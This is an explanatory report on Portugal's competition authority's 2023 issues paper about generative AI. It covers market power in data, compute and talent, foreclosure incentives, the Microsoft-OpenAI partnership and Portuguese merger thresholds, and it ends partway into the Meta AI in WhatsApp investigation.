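# The Portuguese Competition Authority's 2023 issues paper on competition and generative AI

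## What the paper is and how it describes generative AI

In November 2023 the Autoridade da Concorrência (AdC), Portugal's competition authority, published *Competition and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about where market power might build up in a young industry. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. It became famous with ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and the AdC had followed the sector since about that time. The paper came out early compared with the work of most other authorities mentioned here. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had issued its first report two months before, but the European Commission and the French authority did not open consultations until 2024, according to a chronology that the business group BIAC contributed to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*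 (2024).

The AdC's central claim is that established digital firms may start with what it calls accumulated advantages in generative AI. The models need a great deal of data and computing power, the latter supplied by the specialised chips that train and run them and the cloud services that rent those chips out. Established firms already have both from their other businesses. The AdC expected markets of this kind to be prone to high concentration and to strategies for shutting rivals out. The secretariat's background note for the same committee hearing, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024), summarises the argument in these terms, with a "may" at nearly every step. The AdC was describing what could go wrong and did not accuse any firm of wrongdoing. The secretariat was even more cautious about the risks it listed itself, calling them speculative and finding no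 evidence that they were yet impeding competition.

Much of the claim rests on economies of scale, a fall in cost per unit as output grows. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends €50 million to train a model, and each answer costs one cent in computing. The average cost of an answer is €5.01 if customers ask 10 million questions, but 1.5 cents if they ask 10 billion. A newcomer with few customers has to recover the same €50 million from far fewer answers. The computing cost, though, stays at one cent per answer however many questions customers ask. In *Crafting the Regulatory Ecosystem for AI*, the AdC's president, Nuno Cunha Rodrigues (2025), singled out AI's high running costs, on top of its high development costs, as unusual in the digital sector.

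### What an issues paper can do

The AdC classes the document as an issues paper, a non-binding text in which an authority sets out the competition questions it sees in a sector. It is part of the AdC's advocacy work, which aims to persuade governments and firms, rather than its enforcement work, in which it can fine companies and attach conditions to mergers. In its contribution to the OECD's *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025), the AdC explained that it uses the format because an issues paper has much the same aims as a full market study, but the AdC can time it to fit events in the market and need not include recommendations. Its earlier issues papers covered digital ecosystems, big data and algorithms (2019); anticompetitive agreements in labour markets (2021); and competition in a period of inflation (2022).

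Such a paper is not binding. Even the recommendations of a full Portuguese market study take effect only if policymakers are willing to act on them. The AdC cannot impose binding remedies on a whole market after investigating it, as authorities in some other countries can. It can impose remedies when it reviews a merger or decides an antitrust case, but these apply only to the company concerned.

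Under Article 61 of the Portuguese Competition Act, the Portuguese Competition Authority (AdC) can carry out market studies and sector inquiries, in which it can question any person or firm within its jurisdiction and request documents. It needs a company's consent to examine or audit that company during a study. If it finds evidence of unlawful conduct, it can open a formal investigation.

Short of that, an issues paper works mainly as a warning. The OECD secretariat cited the Portuguese paper as an example of a statement that warns firms, and thought that such statements might also encourage people who know of anticompetitive conduct to report it. The AdC warned that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if the risks materialised in Portugal. Cunha Rodrigues, who heads the AdC and calls the paper "seminal", believes that published analysis nudges firms towards better behaviour and reduces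 uncertainty about the authority's approach. He gave no example of a firm that had changed its behaviour for this reason, and such an effect would be hard to observe.

Firmer evidence that an issues paper can be the start of an enforcement case comes from financial technology. In October 2018 the AdC published an issues paper on "fintech" companies, which use new technology to offer financial services, focusing on payments and crowdfunding. It identified several barriers to entry, which are costs or obstacles that a new firm faces and that established firms do not face or have already overcome. The fintech companies needed customers' account data and access to the systems that clear and settle payments, and they depended for both on incumbents they competed with, such as banks. The AdC saw a risk of foreclosure, which is conduct that denies or worsens rivals' access to an input or to customers,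 and it recommended measures to lower the barriers.

To follow up on its 2018 paper, the AdC sent a questionnaire to 139 fintech companies between July and September 2020, and 88 answered. Its report of March 2021 found that obstacles to competition persisted and that most of the measures it had recommended were not yet fully implemented, so the 2018 paper had achieved little as advocacy by then. But the contact with fintech companies had also produced signs of a possible offence, and the AdC opened a case in November 2020.

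The case was against SIBS, the group behind Portugal's Multibanco payment network and the MB WAY payment service. The payments news service Vixio reported that SIBS required card issuers and acquirers, the firms that enable shops to accept cards, to buy its processing services if they wanted access to its payment schemes, a practice known as tying. Other European processors could have done the work, and some acquirers could have processed their own transactions. The practice lasted about three years, during which SIBS held more than 90 percent of the processing markets. The AdC raided the group's Lisbon premises in January and February 2021, sent it formal objections in July 2022 and announced its decision in March 2024. It fined SIBS €13.8 million, according to the law firm SRS Legal (2024). In late 2025 the case was still under judicial review.

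The AdC based the decision on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 11 of the Portuguese Competition Act. Both prohibit abusing a dominant position but not holding one. Article 102 applies where the abuse may affect trade between member states. A firm is dominant if it has enough market power to act largely independently of its rivals and customers.

The fine came almost five and a half years after the 2018 issues paper. The link between the two is looser than the dates suggest, since the lead came from the AdC's contact with fintech companies in 2020, not from the 2018 analysis. For generative AI to follow a similar path, the AdC would probably also need to question the companies that buy access to models, data or chips. The follow-up it reported to the OECD at the end of 2025 instead consisted of three short papers, on data (September 2024), access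 to AI models (December 2024) and talent (July 2025). Another practical difference is that SIBS is a Portuguese company with premises in Lisbon, whereas the best-known developers of generative AI are foreign firms that larger authorities are also watching.

### How the AdC draws the supply chain

*Competition and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of slides about the paper by the Autoridade da Concorrência (AdC), describes generative AI as a technology that captures patterns in its training material and can replicate them in new content. The slides also set out who supplies what to whom, which the AdC needed to establish before it could identify where a firm might shut out its rivals. Training is followed by a foundation model, some additional customisation, and an application with its user interface, with plugins attached at the end.

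To illustrate the chain, suppose a small company in Lisbon wants to sell Portuguese lawyers a program that answers legal questions and drafts contracts.

The Lisbon company first needs a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. This gives the assistant its general command of language, including Portuguese. The company is very unlikely to train one itself, so it has to get one from another developer. The AdC notes that access to these models can be more or less open. At the more closed end, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and the company, usually for a fee, sends it questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. At the more open end, which the AdC's slides call "open source", the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds,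 and the company can run and adapt its own copy.

A general model will have learned some Portuguese law, but perhaps not enough for a practising lawyer. The company therefore fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The dataset might contain court judgments, statutes and a few thousand legal questions with answers that experienced lawyers have checked. The Autoridade da Concorrência gives fine-tuning as one example of transfer learning, which means reusing what a model has learned on one task to help it with another.

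The application is the part that the customer sees. For example, a lawyer might paste a lease into a legal application and ask whether the early termination clause is valid. The company that offers the application has to design the interface, keep client documents confidential and find law firms willing to pay, but it does not need to have built the underlying model.

Plugins, which the AdC compares to apps ("apps for AI"), are software components that add features. One plugin might let the legal assistant look up the current text of a statute in Portugal's official gazette instead of relying on whatever version was in the model's training data. Another might file the finished contract in the law firm's document system. The AdC's slides include a real example from the time. The authority used the image generator DALL-E 3, as a plugin inside ChatGPT, to make a set of pictures of Alice in Wonderland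 at the door of Dracula's castle.

The AdC divides this chain into development and deployment. Development covers training a foundation model and fine-tuning it for specific tasks. Deployment is the use of the model, as when the lawyer asks about the lease and gets a reply. The OECD secretariat treats fine-tuning as a separate stage between the two, because the costs of entry vary from stage to stage. That distinction is useful for the Lisbon company, which could afford to fine-tune a model long before it could afford to train one from nothing.

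According to the AdC, developing and deploying generative AI both require data, computing power and know-how. To develop the legal assistant, the company relies on the huge body of text used to train the foundation model and then on the much smaller legal collection. Once the product is in use, the company needs up-to-date statutes, and lawyers' corrections to its drafts may help improve the next version. Training uses a large amount of computing power at once, and every answer after that uses more, which the company pays for directly or through the price of the API. The company also needs engineers who can train and adapt models, and lawyers who can tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. A company can lack any of these three inputs, and each may be hard for a new firm to obtain.

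According to the slides, one party may also carry out all of these steps, or different parties may. The competition questions largely depend on which is the case. If the developer of the foundation model has no legal product, it gains when the Lisbon company does well, because the company then buys more access. But if the developer launches its own legal assistant, it competes with its customer and might raise the price of access, hold back its newest model or close the API to legal services altogether. Any of these could amount to foreclosure.

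Such conduct would not necessarily be illegal. If the Lisbon company could easily switch to one of half a dozen comparable models, the developer would probably not be dominant, and Articles 102 and 11 would leave it free to choose its customers. If there were no real alternative, the same refusal could be an abuse, but an authority would still have to define the market, prove dominance and show that the conduct was abusive. The AdC did this for SIBS but does not have to do so in an issues paper.

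### The risks and determinants in the paper

The AdC names three potential risks to competition:

- leveraging, the use of market power in one market to gain an advantage in another, when firms integrate generative AI into other products;
- restrictions on access to generative AI models;
- restrictions on access to the data needed to develop generative AI.

From these risks, and from what national authorities had learned in earlier work on digital markets, the Autoridade da Concorrência then mapped six key determinants of competition in the sector:

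- accumulated advantages;
- access to cloud services and hardware;
- data;
- open source;
- access to AI models;
- innovation.

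## Data, computing power and know-how as barriers to entry

According to the OECD secretariat's summary, the AdC argues that generative AI models' need for data and computing power creates strong scale effects. Established firms already hold both inputs, so the market may become highly concentrated. This does not necessarily follow, because the number of firms that a market with high fixed costs can support depends on its size. If customers spend €1 billion a year, they can pay for a handful of models that cost €100 million each, and if they spend €100 billion, they can pay for many more. The argument also depends on newcomers being unable to rent or license what established firms already own. OpenAI had no search engine, social network or cloud business when it released ChatGPT, but it had the backing of Microsoft, which owns all three.

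The barrier to entry depends partly on what a newcomer wants to build, since fine-tuning an existing model takes less data and computing power than training a foundation model.

### What scale does to costs

As an invented example, suppose that training a foundation model costs €100 million and serving each user costs €2 a year. A large firm has 50 million users in its first year, and an entrant has 1 million. The entrant can train its own model or fine-tune an open one for €1 million.

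| | Users | Development cost per user | Serving cost per user | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, own model | 50 million | €2 | €2 | €4 |
| Entrant, own model | 1 million | €100 | €2 | €102 |
| Entrant, fine-tuned open model | 1 million | €1 | €2 | €3 |

An entrant that trains its own model needs 50 million users to match the large firm's cost of €4 per user. With a fine-tuned open model, it needs only 500,000. The benefit of size also levels off. If the large firm doubled its users to 100 million, its cost per user would fall from €4 to €3, and further growth could not take it below €2.

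The example treats the two products as equally good, although a €100 million model may do things that a small open model cannot. It also assigns the whole training cost to one year, but a model may earn money for longer, or may need replacing sooner than its developer hoped. The large firm may have lower serving costs, since some cloud providers design their own chips. It could also fine-tune the same open model, which would bring its cost down to €2.02.

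The most important omission is the data that a firm gains from its users. A firm with 50 million users receives roughly 50 times as many questions, corrections and abandoned drafts as one with a million. If the firm can use this data to improve its model, the better model attracts more users, who supply more data. An entrant with lower costs could still fall further behind in quality. In 2024 the secretariat considered this feedback loop relatively unimportant so far but highly uncertain, and thought it might matter more in specialised uses. Legal drafting might be one such use, if most Portuguese law firms were already correcting contracts drafted by the same assistant.

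### Open models as a way in

The cheap route in the example depends on somebody publishing a good model. The AdC listed open source among its determinants in 2023, and the supply of open models has since grown. In *Inteligencia artificial, competencia y regulación*, an article for a 2025 Spanish competition yearbook, Robles Martín-Laborda noted that more than a million open models were available on the sharing platform Hugging Face in December 2024.

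Open models have also improved in quality. In a March 2024 analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters and Kullas feared that one or a few foundation models would take most of the market. In their follow-up, *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (2026), they found that by January 2026 the market was notably more competitive than they had expected, partly because of open models. On some benchmarks, the lead of closed models over open ones had shrunk from 8 percent to 1.7 percent in a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open V3 model for a reported $5.6 million, which covers the final training run but not the earlier research.

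Customers have been slower to switch to open models. Küsters and Kullas cite Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models and handles about 1 percent of the world market. Closed models accounted for 80 percent of usage there, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Users often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better. Nagle and Yue estimate the forgone savings at $24.8 billion for 2025, but they extrapolated this figure from a small and probably unusual part of the market. Küsters and Kullas suspect that switching costs, brand loyalty and poor information explain these choices. If they are right, the entrant in the example could charge €3 and still lose customers to the firm charging €4. Open models remove most of the training cost, but they do not bring in customers, and their developers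 can stop publishing them.

### Data

In 2023 the AdC identified data as a determinant of competition and described restricted access to data as a risk. Robles Martín-Laborda doubts that data give the large platforms a significant advantage, because each further batch improves a model less than the one before and developers have begun to build smaller, cheaper models with similar performance. He adds that most of the data used in foundation models come from public sources. Hugging Face alone offered more than 250,000 free datasets in December 2024. He cites the AdC's 2023 paper, among other works, for the point that developers seem to use licensed and synthetic data mainly for fine-tuning.

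Some useful data is not public, however. Google owns YouTube and may be able to control access to its video transcripts, an example the OECD secretariat took from earlier research. The AdC discussed proprietary data further in its short paper of September 2024, after the legal status of public data had become less certain. Rights-holders had begun to sue developers, as when the New York Times sued OpenAI, and developers were signing licences instead. Some licences cover training, while others cover "grounding", in which a model repeatedly draws on a source, such as a newspaper's current articles, to answer questions. According to *AdC identifies a series of competitive issues in data access* (2024), a summary of the paper by the law firm Morais Leitão, the AdC thought that this shift from public to proprietary data could raise barriers to entry and strengthen incumbents. Exclusive licences,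 or better terms for some developers than for others, would make both effects worse.

The AdC suggested that data owners offer their material through open APIs, bundle licences into packages and charge on a pay-as-you-go basis. Charging by use addresses the scale problem. A flat fee of €10 million a year costs the large firm in the example 20 cents per user and the entrant €10, whereas under pay-as-you-go pricing both firms pay the same for each article. Actual deals can be far larger than €10 million. Küsters and Kullas cite press reports that Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year and that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years.

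The AdC accepted that synthetic data, which developers generate, often with another model, can lower entry barriers, make data cheaper to acquire and help to protect privacy. But it thought that problems of performance, reliability, error and bias would leave firms with real data at an advantage. Developments since then have somewhat weakened that argument. DeepSeek used mainly synthetic data, including 600,000 reasoning samples, to fine-tune its R1 model, with large gains in mathematics and coding. Küsters and Kullas also report that training has shifted from text collected in bulk from the internet towards carefully built practice tasks. They judge that concerns about data have grown modestly since 2024 but remain moderate, and they worry less about data than about any other part of the supply chain.

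The AdC's 2024 paper also covered preprocessing as a barrier. Before training, a developer has to filter out poor material, remove duplicates and decide how to mix sources. The AdC called this work a key differentiating factor between models. It takes computing power, time and experienced staff, so a firm with access to the same public text as its rivals can still end up with a worse training set. Well-documented open models help newcomers learn from other developers' choices.

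Morais Leitão listed access to user data among the issues that deserved closer treatment. Public datasets are a poor substitute for records of how millions of people use a particular product, so if data do turn out to protect incumbents, it will probably be user data.

### Know-how

The AdC's 2023 issues paper included know-how among the three things that generative AI requires, but its lists of risks and determinants did not mention skilled workers. The AdC covered them in a short paper in July 2025. According to the law firm PLMJ's newsletter, *Competition law and policy* (2025), the AdC started from a shortage of AI specialists. When specialists are scarce, the most obvious way to recruit them is to hire them from competitors, and firms have reasons to prevent this.

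Firms can use restrictive clauses in employment contracts to keep know-how from rivals. A non-compete clause may stop an engineer from joining or founding a rival. A clause requiring departing staff to repay their training costs makes leaving expensive, and confidentiality or intellectual property clauses can limit what they may do after they leave. Many such clauses have a legitimate purpose, since an employer may not pay for training if its staff can leave immediately afterwards. The AdC was concerned about a firm that is dominant in the relevant labour market using them in a way likely to exclude rivals.

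Firms can also agree not to hire each other's employees, or to fix wages. These no-poach and wage-fixing agreements are likely to break competition law even if none of the firms is dominant. In an acqui-hire, a company hires a rival's key staff, and often licenses its technology, instead of buying the rival. The AdC noted that some acqui-hires may count as mergers.

The AdC has punished no-poach arrangements, though not in AI. It fined a Portuguese association of employment and human resources companies €4.519 million for a no-poach clause that was in its code of ethics from 1987 to 2025, according to PLMJ's *News* (2026).

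It is harder to judge how much the shortage protects established firms. Robles Martín-Laborda saw little sign that developers struggled to find qualified staff or capital. Küsters and Kullas still consider talent scarce and note its concentration in a few American cities, yet they point to the French developer Mistral, founded by former researchers from Meta and Google's DeepMind. Mobility matters because people trained at large firms can leave to compete with them, as Mistral's founders did. The OECD secretariat expected supply and demand to balance in the longer term, but warned that a temporary shortage could have lasting effects if first movers gain a durable lead.

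### Computing power

The AdC's original argument has the most support on computing power. In 2023 the AdC listed access to cloud services and hardware as a determinant of competition and saw a risk of exclusionary strategies in both markets. It gave much more detail in its contribution to the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The most widely used AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC is the main manufacturer of the most advanced ones, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory they need.

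A newcomer to chipmaking needs a lot of capital, intellectual property and access to a specialised factory. The AdC pointed out that these are traditional barriers, unlike those that protect a social network, which people join because their friends are there. Existing producers cannot expand quickly either, so strong demand has led to scarcity and higher prices. As a sign of this, the AdC quoted a European Commission merger decision in which Nvidia forecast a gross margin of around 75 percent for its 2025 financial year, compared with 34 percent in 2000.

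Nvidia also benefits from a network effect in software. Its CUDA platform lets programmers use its GPUs for general calculation and comes with hundreds of ready-made libraries. As more developers write for CUDA, more tools and optimisations appear for it, which makes Nvidia's chips more attractive to other developers. A company that wants to switch to a cheaper chip may have to rewrite and retest much of its code. The AdC's 2025 note described this lock-in without naming CUDA, but its February 2026 paper on chips did name it, as MLex's *Nvidia's position in AI stack catches Portuguese authority's eye* (2026) reported.

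Küsters and Kullas call computing power the most significant bottleneck and the one that most urgently needs attention from competition authorities, despite some competition from Google's own chips and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. They acknowledge that most developers rent chips through the cloud, paying by the hour instead of a huge sum upfront, which is a serious objection to the claim that newcomers cannot get computing power. But they also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 63 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, and cite estimates of 80 to 92 percent for Nvidia's share of AI chips.

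Public supercomputers are another possible source of computing power. The EU, Portugal and Spain jointly financed one, Deucalion, in Guimarães. A voucher programme called InovIA gives start-ups and smaller firms time on such machines. Each initial voucher includes 1,000 GPU hours over six months, enough to run one GPU for about six weeks. That could be very useful to the Lisbon company that wants to fine-tune a model for lawyers, but it would not get the company far in training a foundation model. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, DeepSeek's $5.6 million would buy 2.8 million hours, as many as 2,800 vouchers provide.

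The EU intends to set up larger public facilities, including at least 19 "AI Factories" around supercomputers, and the European Commission plans a further €20 billion for "gigafactories" that could train the most complex models. The AdC believes that a few global firms would be more likely to dominate without public capacity. It also recognises that a public body can distort competition by favouring certain firms when allocating scarce computing hours, so it wants transparent, objective and non-discriminatory rules. A large private data centre in the same country does not necessarily help local developers. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, that will use 12,600 of Nvidia's latest chips.

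### Entry and prices since 2023

The broadest objection to the AdC's argument is that firms have kept entering. In 2023, the Bruegel working paper *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models* described the markets for models, data and computing power as competitive. *Prompt (market) response* (2025), by the consultancy RBB Economics, found high levels of investment, entry and innovation and no evidence of the concentration or foreclosure that observers had feared. RBB prepared the report for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology industry group that supported the work. CCIA also commissioned a report on AI and competition from Copenhagen Economics, a consultancy that the OECD secretariat cites for the view that the risks are low.

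The industry's support is a reason to read these studies carefully, but it does not make them wrong. Küsters and Kullas reached a similar conclusion on foundation models. The studies' limited coverage is a larger problem. RBB's later report on the Asia-Pacific region, which CCIA announced in *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026), covered foundation models, deployment platforms and applications, but not chips, the part of the chain with the strongest evidence of concentration.

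Language model prices have also fallen steeply, with a quality-adjusted OECD index dropping by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Küsters and Kullas cite data from the research group Epoch AI in which the cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These declines benefit companies that build on other firms' models.

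It helps much less if a newcomer wants to compete with the best models, because those models keep improving. Anthropic, founded only in 2021, shows that a young firm can catch up, though it had large investments from Amazon and Google. Küsters and Kullas warn that the competition they found among foundation models may be fragile, because the next generation of systems will need so much capital and energy that the market could concentrate again.

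Vipra and Korinek (2024) had predicted such a split, with a tendency towards concentration among the most capable models and intense competition among those behind them. In the published version of their paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), they described fierce competition among the leading developers but still thought that economies of scale and scope might bring concentration later. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, is more pessimistic. It predicts that the industry will become less competitive over time, partly because the large technology firms control several inputs as well as the products through which AI reaches customers.

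## Vertical integration, partnerships and restricted access

Vertical integration, in which one firm operates at several stages of a supply chain, is common in generative AI. For example, a technology firm that rents out chips, trains models and sells office software can both supply a smaller AI company and compete with it. The OECD secretariat did not see vertical integration as inherently anticompetitive, but considered it the shared cause of many of the risks it discussed. Vertical integration also explains many of the AdC's concerns in 2023.

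### How the three risks work

The AdC's leveraging risk concerns firms that build generative AI into products people already use. Suppose most Portuguese law firms write contracts in the same word processor, and its maker adds a legal assistant that appears as a button beside the text. A lawyer who prefers the Lisbon company's assistant has to find it, get it approved and pay for it separately. The maker may therefore win customers with a worse product. In 2024 the OECD secretariat thought that stand-alone AI applications had little trouble reaching consumers, but that this could change as firms with large customer bases added AI to their platforms. Those firms would not need to exclude rivals, since many people keep the default.

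The second risk is that the owner of a model refuses access to companies that build on it, or gives them worse terms. The owner may also learn from how these companies use the model. If the Lisbon company's queries run on the owner's servers and the contract lets the owner analyse them, the owner can see which tasks lawyers pay for and copy the most profitable ones. The secretariat raised the more general concern that a supplier could use information from its rivals to compete against them.

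Data holders can restrict access in a similar way, even if they have no AI product. A legal publisher with the only annotated collection of Portuguese judgments might license it to a single developer because that developer will pay more for exclusivity than several would pay for ordinary licences. Cunha Rodrigues is particularly concerned about datasets that are hard to replace or replicate.

Leveraging is the broadest term competition lawyers use for such conduct, and the button in the word processor is an example. The maker could go further by tying, as SIBS did, and sell the word processor only to law firms that also buy the assistant. Self-preferencing means favouring one's own products on a service that rivals also depend on, for example by listing the assistant first in the word processor's plugin store. Closing the interface through which outside assistants read documents would be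 foreclosure. The terms overlap. Tying can also foreclose rivals, because a law firm that has already paid for one assistant has little reason to buy another.

### When cutting off a rival pays

Competition authorities usually assess foreclosure by asking whether a firm can shut out a rival, whether it has an incentive to do so, and how this would affect competition. The European Commission's guidelines on mergers between firms at different stages of a supply chain set out this test.

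As an invented example, a cloud provider with its own AI model rents chips to a rival developer. If it cuts the rival off, it loses €10 million in cloud profit. The rival has 100,000 customers, and each one who switches to the provider's model is worth €200 in profit to the provider. The refusal pays only if the gain exceeds the loss:

customers who switch × €200 > €10 million

The provider comes out ahead only if more than half of the 100,000 customers switch to it. If 60 percent switch, it gains €12 million, which is €2 million more than it loses. If only 30 percent switch, because the others choose a third developer or stop using AI, it gains €6 million, which is €4 million less than it loses.

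The result depends heavily on the €10 million. When chips are scarce, the provider can rent the freed capacity to another customer. It could also keep the rival as a paying customer but give it slower chips or poorer support.

| What the provider does | Cloud profit lost | Customers who must switch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses service and leaves the chips idle | €10 million | 50,000 (50%) |
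| Refuses service and recovers four-fifths of the lost profit from other customers | €2 million | 10,000 (10%) |
| Keeps the rival but gives it worse service | €1 million | 5,000 (5%) |

Worse access can thus be more tempting than outright refusal, and it is harder for an authority to detect.

The incentive matters only if the provider can also harm the rival. If the rival can move to another cloud within a week at a similar price, few of its customers will notice, and the provider will lose a client without doing much damage. Moving is harder if the rival has written its software for one provider's systems or if the other clouds have no spare chips. The effect on competition also depends on how many good models there are, since losing one of two would probably change prices much more than losing one of ten.

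The AdC applied similar reasoning to infrastructure in its 2025 note for the OECD. The cloud providers Amazon and Google now design chips, and the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Intel have launched cloud services. The AdC expected this integration to strengthen firms' incentives to lock developers in, and it saw risks of self-preferencing, poor interoperability and foreclosure. But one of its own examples, Nvidia's DGX Cloud Lepton, pools spare chips from several cloud companies, so developers can move between them more easily. That may weaken the cloud companies' hold on developers while strengthening Nvidia's.

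### What integration can save

Integration can also lower prices, partly by removing a second profit margin. The OECD secretariat noted that an integrated firm may have lower transaction costs and better information, and may offer customers a better service.

Suppose a cloud provider and a developer, each without competitors, together supply an AI service that costs €2 per subscriber a month in computing. At a monthly price of €p, the service attracts 10 − p million subscribers. If the two firms are independent, the provider makes the most profit by charging the developer €6 per subscriber, and the developer then does best by charging subscribers €8. Two million people subscribe, and the firms make €12 million a month between them. If the firms merge, the merged company makes the most profit by charging subscribers €6. Four million people subscribe and monthly profit rises to €16 million,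 so both the company and its customers gain.

The gain is smaller when either firm faces competition, because that firm's margin is already thinner, and a well-designed contract can sometimes achieve the same result without a merger. Under EU law, a dominant firm that relies on such efficiencies to defend its conduct must show that they outweigh the harm to consumers, that the conduct was necessary to achieve them and that effective competition remains. The maker of the word processor could easily defend a button that saves lawyers from copying text between programs, but it would have more trouble explaining why the button can open only its own assistant.

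### Models that start open and then close

In a short paper of December 2024, the AdC returned to how outside developers get access to AI models and examined how openness affects competition. According to MLex's *Access to AI models draws warning from Portuguese antitrust authority* (2024), the AdC warned that developers of foundation models may have incentives to make it harder for downstream companies to compete. It gave the example of a lock-in strategy in which a developer closes a model that was initially open.

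A developer cannot take back parameters that others have already downloaded. If the Lisbon company built its assistant on an open model, it can usually keep running its copy, depending on the licence. But the copy will become outdated, and the developer may offer the next version only through a paid API. By then the company will have tests, software and staff experience suited to the developer's models. If switching to an equally good alternative would cost €300,000, and the company plans three years ahead, the developer can charge up to about €100,000 a year more than the alternative before switching saves the company money.

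This strategy works only if customers did not expect it and have few alternatives. In 2026 the supply of good open models makes it less likely to succeed, since a company that loses access to one can often adapt another. Closing a model is not unlawful in itself, and developers may have good reasons for it, such as recovering the cost of training or preventing misuse. The AdC's example is most worrying where one family of open models has become the standard for a group of applications.

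### Partnerships and the case of Microsoft and OpenAI

Partnerships can create some of the same incentives as vertical integration without a merger. The 2023 paper did not emphasize partnerships. They are not among the three risks or six determinants listed in the Autoridade da Concorrência's slides, and the OECD's summary of the paper does not mention them.

The AdC's president, Cunha Rodrigues, gave a fuller account in September 2025. He accepted that vertical integration, agreements and partnerships may improve efficiency, but was concerned that dominant firms integrating AI into products such as cloud services, on which AI developers rely, might favour their own products or make it harder for others to enter and expand. His example was a foundation model owner with market power that reserves preferential or exclusive access for its own downstream generative AI. Two months later, the AdC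 told the OECD that exclusive deals and partnerships were also becoming more common in chips, and that long-term exclusive supply agreements could further concentrate computing capacity.

The best-known partnership is between Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the OECD secretariat, Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023 and held a 49 percent stake in January 2024. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and both companies could sell products based on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI gained computing power that it could hardly have afforded alone, and Microsoft gained leading models for its software. The arrangement helped a newcomer enter the market but tied it to one of the largest established firms.

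Several authorities examined whether the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI was a merger. In November 2023, the month of the AdC's paper, Germany's Bundeskartellamt decided that the companies did not have to notify it of the partnership. It believed that Microsoft had gained "material competitive influence" over OpenAI, but OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany in 2019 and 2021. OpenAI did have substantial operations there by 2023, so the companies might have to notify the authority of further deals.

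In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's competition commissioner, said that EU merger rules did not apply either, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission continued to ask about the exclusivity clauses under antitrust rules. The CMA decided only in March 2025 that it, too, had no jurisdiction. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. Joel Bamford, its head of mergers, cautioned that this did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

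None of these authorities decided whether the partnership harmed competition. Under merger law, they first had to establish who controlled OpenAI, or whether it did enough business in the country, and they never assessed the exclusive cloud contract. The form of a deal can matter more than its size. In September 2024 the CMA decided that it could review Microsoft's acqui-hire of the start-up Inflection as a merger, and then cleared it. OpenAI was a far more important company, but Microsoft had not taken control of it.

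Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusivity through negotiation. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and in October 2025 it gave that up too. Under the October terms, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's restructured business, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Other companies could still buy API access to OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud, although this exclusivity was due to end if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. By then OpenAI had also signed partnerships with Nvidia and AMD. Its much greater freedom to choose suppliers supports the argument for leaving such arrangements to the market. But a start-up with less bargaining power might not have obtained the same terms, and a purchase commitment this large can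 tie a customer to a supplier even without an exclusivity clause.

### Which deals Portugal can review

Cunha Rodrigues also worried that harmful mergers might escape review. Many countries require firms to notify a merger only if their turnover exceeds certain thresholds, and a promising AI start-up may have almost no turnover. He warned against underestimating market-share thresholds, which Portugal also uses, and thought they could help protect potential competition.

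Under Article 37 of the Portuguese Competition Act, companies have to notify the AdC of a merger that meets any one of three conditions:

- it gives them, or increases, a share of at least 50 percent of a Portuguese market;
- it gives them, or increases, a share of between 30 and 50 percent, and at least two of the companies each had a turnover of more than €5 million in Portugal;
- their combined turnover in Portugal exceeds €100 million, and at least two of them each had more than €5 million.

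Market-share thresholds can require firms to notify the AdC of deals that fall below the turnover threshold. Suppose that a firm with 60 percent of a €50 million Portuguese market for legal software buys a start-up with 2 percent. Their turnovers are €30 million and €1 million, far below the €100 million threshold, but they still have to notify the deal because it raises a share that is already above 50 percent.

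Portugal's market-share thresholds for merger review have limits that matter in AI. A start-up that has not yet sold anything in Portugal may add nothing to the buyer's share, although it may be a future competitor that the AdC would want to protect. Shares also depend on how the authority defines the market, which is difficult when products change every few months. The thresholds apply only to deals that give a firm control over another business. If Microsoft did not control OpenAI, they would not have helped the AdC to review the partnership.

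National merger thresholds became more important after the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Illumina's purchase of Grail in 2024. The ruling stopped the European Commission from accepting referrals of mergers that national authorities could not review under their own laws. Some countries, including Italy, can still "call in" certain mergers below their thresholds. Italy's authority used this power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software manages work on AI chips. The Commission accepted the referral and approved the deal, but Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

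### Meta's assistant in WhatsApp

The clearest test so far of the AdC's warning about leveraging is a case about WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority began investigating Meta for building its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp and placing it more prominently than rival services. This closely matched the first risk the AdC identified. The case soon widened to cover the exclusion of rivals.

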